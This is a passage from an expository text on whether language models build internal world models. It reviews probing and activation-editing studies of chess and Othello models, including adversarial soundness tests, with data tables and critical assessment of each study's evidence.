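It also takes a shortcut when an object leaves a box. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the activation at "jar" carries a mark that makes the model less likely to name a jar later, whichever box the question is about. This shortcut always works in the original test, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail on three kinds of text not in that test. The table shows how often the models wrongly omitted the object.

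| New kind of text | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes contain a pill, the text removes one, then asks about the other box | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes a peach, puts it into another box, then asks about that box | 62 | 1 |

The first case is a little unfair because the instruction contradicts the text, but the second is clear and both models still got it wrong. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark in the two-pill cases that the models had failed, both models named the missing pill about three quarters of the time.

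## Chess models trained on move lists

The move list of a chess game never shows the board, but it determines where every piece stands after each move. Researchers can therefore use chess to test whether a language model tracks the state behind a text, without having to invent scenarios about beakers or boxes. Millions of recorded games are free to download, the rules never change, and a program can check whether any predicted move is legal. It is also easy to test a model on unfamiliar inputs, because a few random moves produce a position that nobody has played before.

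### From the start square to the end square

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested a chess model without a probe. They used a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. Letters a to h mark the columns of the board and numbers 1 to 8 mark the rows, so `g1f3` moves the piece on g1 to f3 without identifying it as a knight. Each square is one token, so if the input ends with a start square, the model next predicts the end square.

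Suppose the game so far is `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`, and the next token is `f1`. White's bishop has been on f1 since the start, and moving the e2 pawn opened one of its diagonals, so the legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model is not representing a bishop on f1, because bishops cannot move sideways. Predicting g2 would suggest that it is not tracking the white pawn there. If the last token is `f3` instead, the model has to connect that square with the third move and with the knight that started on g1.

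Toshniwal and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. They tested these networks on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into other games, and made sure that none of these move sequences occurred in the training data. In each position, they gave the model the start square of the piece the player moved next and, separately, the start square of another piece that could have moved. The last three columns count the errors for the piece the player moved.

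| Training games | Legal, piece the player moved (%) | Legal, another piece (%) | Impossible for that kind of piece | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

When trained on enough games, the model almost never mistakes one kind of piece for another, although the text never names a piece. Errors that involve several pieces decline more slowly. Toshniwal and colleagues suspected that the model may imitate how players avoid blocked paths and checks instead of learning a general rule. The model also scored lower when prompted to move a piece other than the one the player moved. This fits their suspicion, because many of those pieces had only poor legal moves, which players rarely make.

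Short runs of tokens can't explain these scores. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited the attention of a model trained on 50,000 games to the 50 most recent tokens, or about 25 moves, its share of legal answers for the player's piece fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. A direct comparison with an n-gram model would still have been useful, because some end squares are legal so often that a model could guess them without knowing the position.

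They also tested more directly whether the model could locate pieces. In some training runs, they inserted a letter for the piece type before a random 15% of the moves, so that they could later end the input with "N" for knight and see which square the model named. After training on 200,000 games, the model at least 99.6% of the time named the square of a piece of the right type that could legally move. But the letters also gave this model some information about the board during training, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from moves alone.

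### Reading and editing the board

All of these tests measure predictions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also examined activations, following earlier work that had read and edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of a simpler board. He trained two GPT-type models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The games were in standard chess notation, such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`, and each character was a token. This notation names the piece (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) but usually omits the square it moved from, so the model has to infer that square.

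The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Karvonen put that setting at about 1300 on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. Memorised games can't explain this, because each of the 100 games he checked differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares to predict which of 12 kinds of piece, if any, the square held. On new games, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. Empty squares inflate the 75% baseline. On an accuracy measure that ignores correctly recognised empty squares, the trained 8-layer model scored 0.99 out of 1 for a player's own bishops, and the untrained one scored 0.49.

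Even so, a model may not use the board that a probe can read from its activations. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained models on records of checkers games. A model trained on random games produced very few valid games, by a strict count in which a single wrong character made a whole game invalid. Yet probes read the board from its activations about as well as from those of a model trained on human games, so good probe scores did not guarantee good play.

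Karvonen therefore intervened on the model's activations in 5,000 positions. In each, he found a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He left the text of the game unchanged and sampled five moves. If the model uses this part of the activations, its moves should be legal on a board without the pawn.

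| Model | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal with the piece deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is limited evidence, because most moves by other pieces are legal with or without the pawn, so the model could score high just by not moving it. The drop on the real board is more informative. If 92.0% of the moves are legal without the pawn and only 85.4% are legal with it, then at least 6.6% of the moves are legal only because the pawn is gone. Karvonen's example is a queen that moves to the square where the deleted pawn still stands on the real board. Suppressing the pawn's own move would not produce such moves, so the edit also changes what the model predicts for other pieces. However, the deletion was not clean, because it also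 made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the activations.

Karvonen looked for a second hidden variable, player strength. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network. To test whether the model uses this information, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations during play.

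| Games against Stockfish, 16 layers | No edit (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The drop in play after subtracting skill is weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage would make a model play worse, although Karvonen did check that over 98% of its moves stayed legal. Damage can't explain why adding skill improved play after random moves. Karvonen argues that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. His skill probe supports this, because it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled. The model evidently estimates how well people play, which would help it predict their moves.

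### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A rate of 99.8% legal moves might suggest that a model has learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested this with a stricter standard, soundness. Let s be any sequence of legal moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

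m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every s after which at least one legal move exists. A sound model may ignore many legal moves, but it never makes an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity did not also ask for a model that can produce every legal move, because an old theorem shows that no learner can be sure of recovering a language exactly from examples, even a very simple language.

Checking every possible game is infeasible, but a single counterexample refutes soundness. Balogh and Jelasity let each model play Black against a program that searches for one. For each legal White move, the program computes the probabilities that the model would assign to its replies, and it plays the move that gives any single illegal reply the highest probability. A variant uses the total probability of all illegal replies instead. The program wins as soon as the model plays an illegal move.

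They trained 24 models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, using six collections of games and four training methods. One method is ordinary next-token prediction, and another trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. The other two combine each of these with a linear probe for the board, trained together with the model. The table covers only the six models trained by ordinary next-token prediction, because the other methods use more than move lists. The last column is for the variant attack. Each program played 1,000 games against each model, starting from ten-move openings in the model's own training data.

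| Training games | Legal moves in new games (%) | Rule broken against random legal moves (%) | Rule broken against the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.14 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 67.3 | 99.4 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77 | 14.9 | 64.4 |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85 | 10.7 | 48.1 |

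Under all four training methods, the models trained on the three largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. Yet none of the 24 models was sound, and even the most resistant broke a rule in 41.7% of its games against the variant attack. The two measurements are compatible because small error rates accumulate over a game. If a model makes legal moves 99.85% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a one in ten chance of making an illegal move in 70 moves (1 − 0.9985⁷⁰). The attack also steers the game towards positions where errors are more likely.

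Balogh and Jelasity also counted it as a rule violation when the model predicted the end of a game too early. About half of the attack's wins against the model trained on ten million random games came this way. For a model trained on Lichess games, it is debatable whether this is an error, because 70% of those games ended early, mostly by resignation. In most other cases, however, the attack won through illegal moves.

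The models trained on Stockfish and Lichess games look much safer than the rest. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because they play sensible moves and so stay in familiar positions. To test this, they started the games with random legal moves. These are the results for the ordinary Lichess model, with the main version of the attack:

| Opening | Rule broken against random legal moves (%) | Rule broken against the attack (%) |
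|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7 | about 39 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 78.5 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 86.4 |

So the model follows the rules much less reliably in unfamiliar positions. Karvonen's explanation for weak play after random moves doesn't account for the illegal moves, because even the weakest players on Lichess make only legal ones. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the model has not captured the true rules of the game. They are right if they mean rules that hold in every position, but a model can fail this all-or-nothing standard of soundness while still tracking most of the board most of the time.

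Balogh and Jelasity's argument that the models have no abstract board independent of game length is weaker. They based it on the fact that many models, especially those trained to spread their probability over all legal moves, collapsed once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. But GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions that no game reached, so even a model with a perfect board could fail there. In a second set of 24 models with Llama's design, which encodes sequence positions differently, some could still make legal moves beyond that point. The Llama models were even less sound overall, and the main attack won 66% of games against the ordinary Lichess one.

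### Whether the model uses the board it encodes

Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether the board that a probe reads from a model affects the model's moves, and concluded that in most of their models it does not.

If a model chose its moves from the board that the probe decodes, it should make illegal moves in positions where the probe is wrong. One test used an opponent that plays whatever legal move most increases the probe's error. The probe's error did rise, but the ordinary Lichess model made an illegal move in only about 6% of these games, fewer than against random moves. When games began with 60 random moves, the figure was 24.5%, half the rate against random play. Only 19% of the illegal moves made against this opponent would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, so the model was usually not choosing a legal move for that incorrect board.

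Training the probe together with the model didn't help much either. The probe's accuracy rose to almost 100% with the larger collections, but the main attack's win rate against the Lichess model only fell from 39% to about 35%.

Finally, Balogh and Jelasity compared two gradients, the directions in which a small change to an activation would most increase an error. One was for the probe's error about the board, and the other was for the model's error in predicting the next token. The two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.966 and 1.000. If the probe and the model depended on the same part of the activation, the directions should often have lined up.

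This is less striking than it sounds because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The probe's gradient also combines its errors on all 64 squares, while the next move may depend on only a few of them.

The more serious limitation is that all these tests used the last layer, where the model has little left to do except choose the next token. The deletions in BERT's last layer had the same weakness. A model could work out the board in its middle layers, use it to choose a move in later ones, and still carry a copy of the board to the last layer, where it no longer affects anything. A probe would read that copy accurately, but confusing the probe would have little effect on the move.

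Karvonen's interventions show that this can happen. He also deleted pieces by editing one layer at a time in his 8-layer model. With no edit, 41.0% of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece deleted.

| Edited layer | Legal with the piece deleted (%) | Change from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
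| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

The edit had almost no effect in the last layer, as expected from Balogh and Jelasity's results, but it worked more than four fifths of the time in the fifth. Someone who had tested only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that this model doesn't use its board representation. Editing either of the first two layers gave worse results than no edit, probably because the model had not yet computed the board state there and the edit disrupted something else.

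Balogh and Jelasity's claim therefore holds for the board in the last layer of their models, but their evidence does not rule out that the models use the board in earlier layers. Karvonen's results do not prove that they do, because his models were smaller and learned from a different notation. Neither experiment edited a middle layer when an attack was about to succeed.

Such an edit could also help explain the illegal moves. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicates that the model's internal board is wrong. But one of the most common errors Balogh and Jelasity found was choosing a piece that cannot move, for instance because other pieces block it or the king is in check. Similarly, the model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games almost always got the type of piece right but sometimes failed to account for pieces blocking its path.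 A model can make these mistakes because its internal board has a piece in the wrong place, or because it misapplies the rules to a correct board.

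## Othello-GPT and the board it reconstructs from moves

Karvonen took his method of reading and editing a chess model's board from earlier experiments on Othello, a game whose move lists reveal even less. An Othello move is just the name of one square, and playing it can change the colour of discs several squares away. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on such lists and looked for the board in its activations. (This is Kenneth Li, not the Belinda Li of the beaker experiments.)

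### Discs that change colour

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot trap anything misses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs wins.

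The Gradient gives E3, D3, C4 as an example of how a game might begin. The table follows three squares near the centre.

| Moves so far | D4 | E4 | E5 | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | black | white | black | Black |
| E3 | black | black | black | White |
| E3 D3 | white | black | black | Black |
| E3 D3 C4 | black | black | black | White |

The disc on D4 turns white and then black again, although D4 never appears in the list of moves. Players can't move there because the centre squares are occupied from the start.

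Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 squares that start empty its own token. The tokens don't indicate that D3 is next to D4, or that discs have colours. The model is an eight-layer GPT, and each activation consists of 512 numbers. They trained it from random parameters on 20 million games that a computer had generated by choosing legal moves at random. These games follow no strategy, so learning which moves are good would not help the model predict the next move.

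On new games of this kind, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second model, trained on championship games between human players, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Li and colleagues had found only about 140,000 of these games, far fewer than the first model was trained on.

To test whether the first model had memorised games, researchers removed every game that starts with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, from the training data. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on 20 million of the remaining games still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Memorised sequences can't explain this, though different openings can sometimes lead to the same board.

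The test does not rule out other surface statistics. For example, if squares next to recent moves are often legal, a model could exploit that after any opening. The error rate is also lenient, because it is based only on the model's most probable move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but grows as the board fills, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

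In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang trained a very small model with one layer and one attention head, the component that brings in information from other positions in the move sequence. Even so, about 95% of its moves were legal, so legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board.

### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white from the activation at the latest move. They used linear probes and two-layer probes, which have one hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of squares the probes got wrong in new positions.

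| After layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, Othello-GPT | Two-layer, untrained network | Two-layer, Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

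An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. When Li and colleagues repeated the training 100 times with different random seeds, the results varied by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. On the championship model, two-layer probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares.

The simplest baseline answers "empty" for every square. Li and colleagues give 52.95% for it in their main text, but a footnote gives an error rate of 47%. The first figure is the error rate and the second must be the accuracy, because on average more than half the squares are occupied. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so it holds an average of 34 discs over the first 59 moves of a full game, which is 53% of the 64 squares.

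The same count explains the scores for the untrained network. The list of moves directly determines which squares are occupied, and even random layers pass this information on. A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of every disc would misclassify about half of the 53% of squares that hold discs, or 26.5% of all squares. This is close to every figure for the untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this kind of score a floor, the level that simple facts about the input already allow.

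The linear probes did little better than this baseline on Othello-GPT. They still misclassified at least 20% of squares, so they mostly failed to tell black discs from white ones. The two-layer probes succeeded, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

Hewitt and Liang's warning about powerful probes applies here, because a two-layer probe might compute the colours itself from simpler information in the activations. The untrained network shows that the probe cannot do this from just any activations that contain the moves, but leaves open how much the probe computes itself when given a trained model's activations.

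### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues therefore changed the board that the probe reads and checked whether the model's predictions changed too. The Gradient illustrates the idea with a crow that sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends later find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their current game. When one of them secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new position.

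The experiment replaces the seeds with activations. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on E6 and the researchers want a black one. They keep the probe fixed and repeatedly adjust the activation x in small steps,

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. Each step makes the desired report more likely.

The researchers edited only the activation at the latest move. Editing it in one layer wasn't enough, because the next layer brought in information from earlier moves and partly restored the original disc state. So they edited the output of layer 4, let the next layer run, edited its output, and continued this way through the last layer. Starting at an earlier or later layer worked less well, much as editing the first and last layers did in Karvonen's chess model.

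Li and colleagues score an edit by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves. If the edited board allows three moves and the model's top three include only two of them, the edit gets two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced.

In 1,000 positions where the edited board could arise in a real game, the model's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited boards. Errors always come in pairs under this scoring, so at least 94% of the edits led to exactly the right set of moves.

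Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result, because the model can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow such a position. It must have combined the edited disc with the rest of the board in some general way, although it might do so with many separate rules for particular lines of squares.

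The same technique can show which discs matter for a particular prediction. Li and colleagues changed each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move dropped. In the model trained on random games, the important discs were almost always the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line, which together make the move legal. The championship model's predictions also depended on many other discs, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

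### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They used the same trained model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. The model has to predict moves for both sides, and with these labels the rule for a legal move is the same for both.

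Under the new labels, a disc that keeps its colour switches between mine and yours whenever the player to move changes. In the opening above, E5 stays black throughout, so its labels are mine, yours, mine, yours. To see how this affects a linear probe, let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Disc | Next to move | s | p | s × p |
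|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| white | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The disc is black exactly when the product sp is +1. A linear probe given s and p can only compute a weighted sum, a·s + b·p + c. This sum would have to be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. The sums in the first two rows are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The sums in the last two rows also add up to 2c, so c would also have to be negative, which means no choice of weights works.

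A hidden layer solves the problem because sp = |s + p| − 1. One hidden unit can compute s + p when that is positive, another can compute −(s + p) when that is positive, and their sum is |s + p|. A two-layer probe could therefore recover a disc's colour with two hidden units, as long as the activation represents s and p linearly.

Nanda and colleagues' linear probes labelled up to 99.6% of squares correctly as mine, yours or empty. For black, white and empty, linear probes reached only about 75%, and even the two-layer probes got no further than 98.7%. Chiu and colleagues trained a new model of the same size on the same kind of data and confirmed the difference. These are the error rates of their linear probes, calculated from the accuracies they report:

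| After layer | Black, white or empty (%) | Mine, yours or empty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 25.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 25.1 | 0.5 |

With the old labels, the error stays close to the 26.5% expected from guessing every disc's colour, as the derivation predicts.

The baselines for the new labels could be better. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network scored only 34% to 37%, less than it would get by always answering "empty", so the probe's training probably went wrong. Choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%. A more demanding baseline would give a linear probe the list of squares that each player has played, which might do well because many discs still belong to whoever placed them. The error rate of 9.2% after the first layer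 could partly reflect this kind of guess. The fall to 0.5% in later layers is harder to explain unless the model tracks which discs have changed colour.

### Editing with a single vector

Because the model encodes the board linearly, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board state without gradient steps. Each linear probe has a direction in activation space for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. They also tried removing discs, which Li and colleagues had not done.

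| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with gradient steps | Errors with vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a fixed vector to the activation worked at least as well as the more elaborate method of editing it with gradient steps. Gradient steps can change an activation in ways that are hard to inspect, and an edit might succeed for reasons unrelated to the board. That is much less likely when the edit only adds one fixed vector.

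These results largely settle the worry about the two-layer probe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the probe might have computed something the model doesn't represent linearly. It did, but it needed only one multiplication per square and didn't have to work out the flips over the course of a game. A linear probe cannot follow a chain of flips, so if it reads the board almost perfectly, the model must have computed nearly all of the board state.

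Li and colleagues' evidence that the model has a board representation and uses it held up under the new analysis, but their conclusion that the representation is nonlinear did not, at least as a claim about the board in general. A linear probe can fail because the information is missing or because the researcher chose unsuitable labels. In a comparison from physics that Nanda and colleagues gave, a network that stores the square of a distance has a code that looks nonlinear to a researcher who searches for the distance and linear to one who searches for its square. Hewitt and Manning had met the same problem when they found that squared distances fitted grammar trees better than plain distances.

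The model also represents changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which discs had just changed colour, and the best reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed discs and false alarms. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs and compared the model's predictions with a board on which that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. It is less precise than the other edits, but it shows that the model's later computation uses this information too.

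### Where the board matters less

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier research with a simple account, in which the model first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the whole board, and that this happened more often towards the end of the game. They compared the layer at which probes first recovered the whole board with the layer at which the model's own output step, if applied early, would first give the right set of moves.

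Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model has a simpler method for such positions. Late in the game most squares are full and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may not need the exact colour of every disc. The pattern remained when they required the probes to recover only 90% of the board, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. They could not tell whether the simpler method would be a cause or a result of the model computing a worse board.

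The model still uses the board in these positions. Editing discs after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Several methods may contribute to the same prediction, so a successful edit shows that the board affects the prediction but doesn't rule out other influences.

Chiu and colleagues edited one layer at a time. Their linear probes decoded the board most accurately in the last layers, but edits had the most effect about halfway through the model. Karvonen later found much the same pattern in chess.

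### Seven other models

Othello-GPT is one small network, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained two versions of each on Othello moves, one already pretrained on text and one not.

When trained on the full set of random games, all 14 versions made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 20,000 games, they had error rates of 24% to 42%. Pretraining on text did not help the models learn from fewer games and often made them worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate after full training was between 2.8% and 6.2%. A legal second move requires an updated board but no planning, so a model with an accurate board after one move should do almost as well on the next. The gap is therefore some evidence against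 a fully reliable board, though Yuan and Søgaard relate it to the difficulty of planning ahead.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared activations between pairs of models. They gave both models the same game, looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how similar the activations were after the mapping. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs. They took this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probing results.

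The comparison is weaker evidence because it shows that two models resemble each other, not that either resembles the board. Two models could agree because both encode which moves have occurred and how far the game has progressed. The models compared had also seen only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many still chose an illegal move at least 24% of the time on random games. The abstract gives "up to 99% accuracy", but the highest reported similarity is 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard's results show that many kinds of network can learn to predict legal Othello moves, but they add little to what Nanda and colleagues had found about the board.

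### Separating squares from colours

Nanda and colleagues' probes use a separate direction for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. The probes don't relate the direction for "mine on D3" to those for "mine on D4" or "yours on D3". A person would think of the board as squares that can each be in one of the same three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the model also represents the board this way.

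Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B, which represents the current position. The score for a square being in a certain state is

r · (B f)

and the probe chooses the state with the highest score. The name comes from the tensor product, an operation that here multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another. In the ideal case, B is the sum of 64 such products, one for each square and its current state. Multiplying by the vectors for a particular square and state then reveals whether the two belong together.

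If the square vectors have 64 numbers each, this probe can copy the 192 directions of an ordinary linear probe. Lee and colleagues therefore limited the square vectors to 52 numbers each and the state vectors to two. This reduced the probe from 98,304 parameters to 56,582, and it still reached 99% accuracy. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size with a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. The 192 directions therefore share a structure that matches the division into squares and states, in addition to being compressible.

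Lee and colleagues then tested the structure with interventions. To change a disc, they replaced its state vector in the sum that makes up B, converted the resulting change in B into a change to the activation, and added that at every layer. The model's predictions matched the new board with almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once. Editing along ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so the interventions confirm that the model uses the board information but don't show which description of it is better.

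The square vectors also contain a rough map of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were direct neighbours. Most of the others lay in the same row, column or diagonal. But neighbouring squares often have related states in real positions, so a probe might learn this map from the positions alone. To check this, they trained the same probe on artificial activations. They gave every combination of square and state a random vector, then added up the vectors for each real position.

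The researchers measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. Distance explained 54% of the variation for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random, unrelated colours. So the positions that occur in Othello explain part of the map in the model's activations, but not all of it. The model learned this geometry from 60 arbitrary tokens, without receiving a board.

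Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores squares and states separately, or that it computes tensor products. Researchers also have to know in advance which things and states to look for. The rules of Othello define them, but nobody has a complete list of those a model would need to represent for ordinary text.

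## Whether Othello-GPT applies rules or many local shortcuts

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT computes a board and uses it to predict moves, but they don't show how it gets from the moves to the board. A programmer would write a single rule that works from any square and, in each of the eight directions, flips any unbroken line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A network could instead learn many special cases, each tied to particular squares, that together give the right board nearly every time. Researchers disagree about whether such a collection would be a world model.

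### Neurons that respond to a few squares

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules. They looked at its individual neurons, of which each layer has 2,048. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and outputs almost nothing unless that sum is positive. The layer multiplies the output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the activation, so a neuron can respond to a pattern by adding new information about the board.

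*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives the example of neuron 421 in the second layer, which responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours", meaning that they belong to the next player's opponent, who just played A4. This is often right. A4 is at the left edge of the board, so if the move traps two discs along the row, they are on B4 and C4, and D4 holds the same player's disc at the far end.

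As described, though, the rule ignores the colours of the discs. Suppose Black plays A4 to trap discs in column A, while B4 is already black and C4 is white. Nothing in row 4 flips, but the neuron still marks C4 as black. Other neurons have to outweigh it for the model to represent the board correctly, a correction the programmer's rule would never need.

Lin and colleagues also found neurons in later layers that respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, and confirmed with interventions that the model's predictions depend on them. The 2025 paper on rule-based neurons automated the search with decision trees, which predict a number through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is C1 empty?" and "Does D2 hold an opposing disc?" For each neuron, the researchers trained a tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's output from the state of every square, the last move and the discs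 it flipped. They allowed at most four questions in a row, so a tree can't describe a neuron that depends on many squares at once.

In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in output for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Linear formulas did worse, which suggests that the neurons respond to combinations of squares. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees left the model's predictions mostly intact, while deleting those neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

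A more specific test used two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern would make a move to that square legal. The researchers switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other.

| Effect on the legal move | All squares, matching pattern | All squares, other pattern | Outer 48 squares, matching pattern | Outer 48 squares, other pattern |
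|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability (% of cases) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
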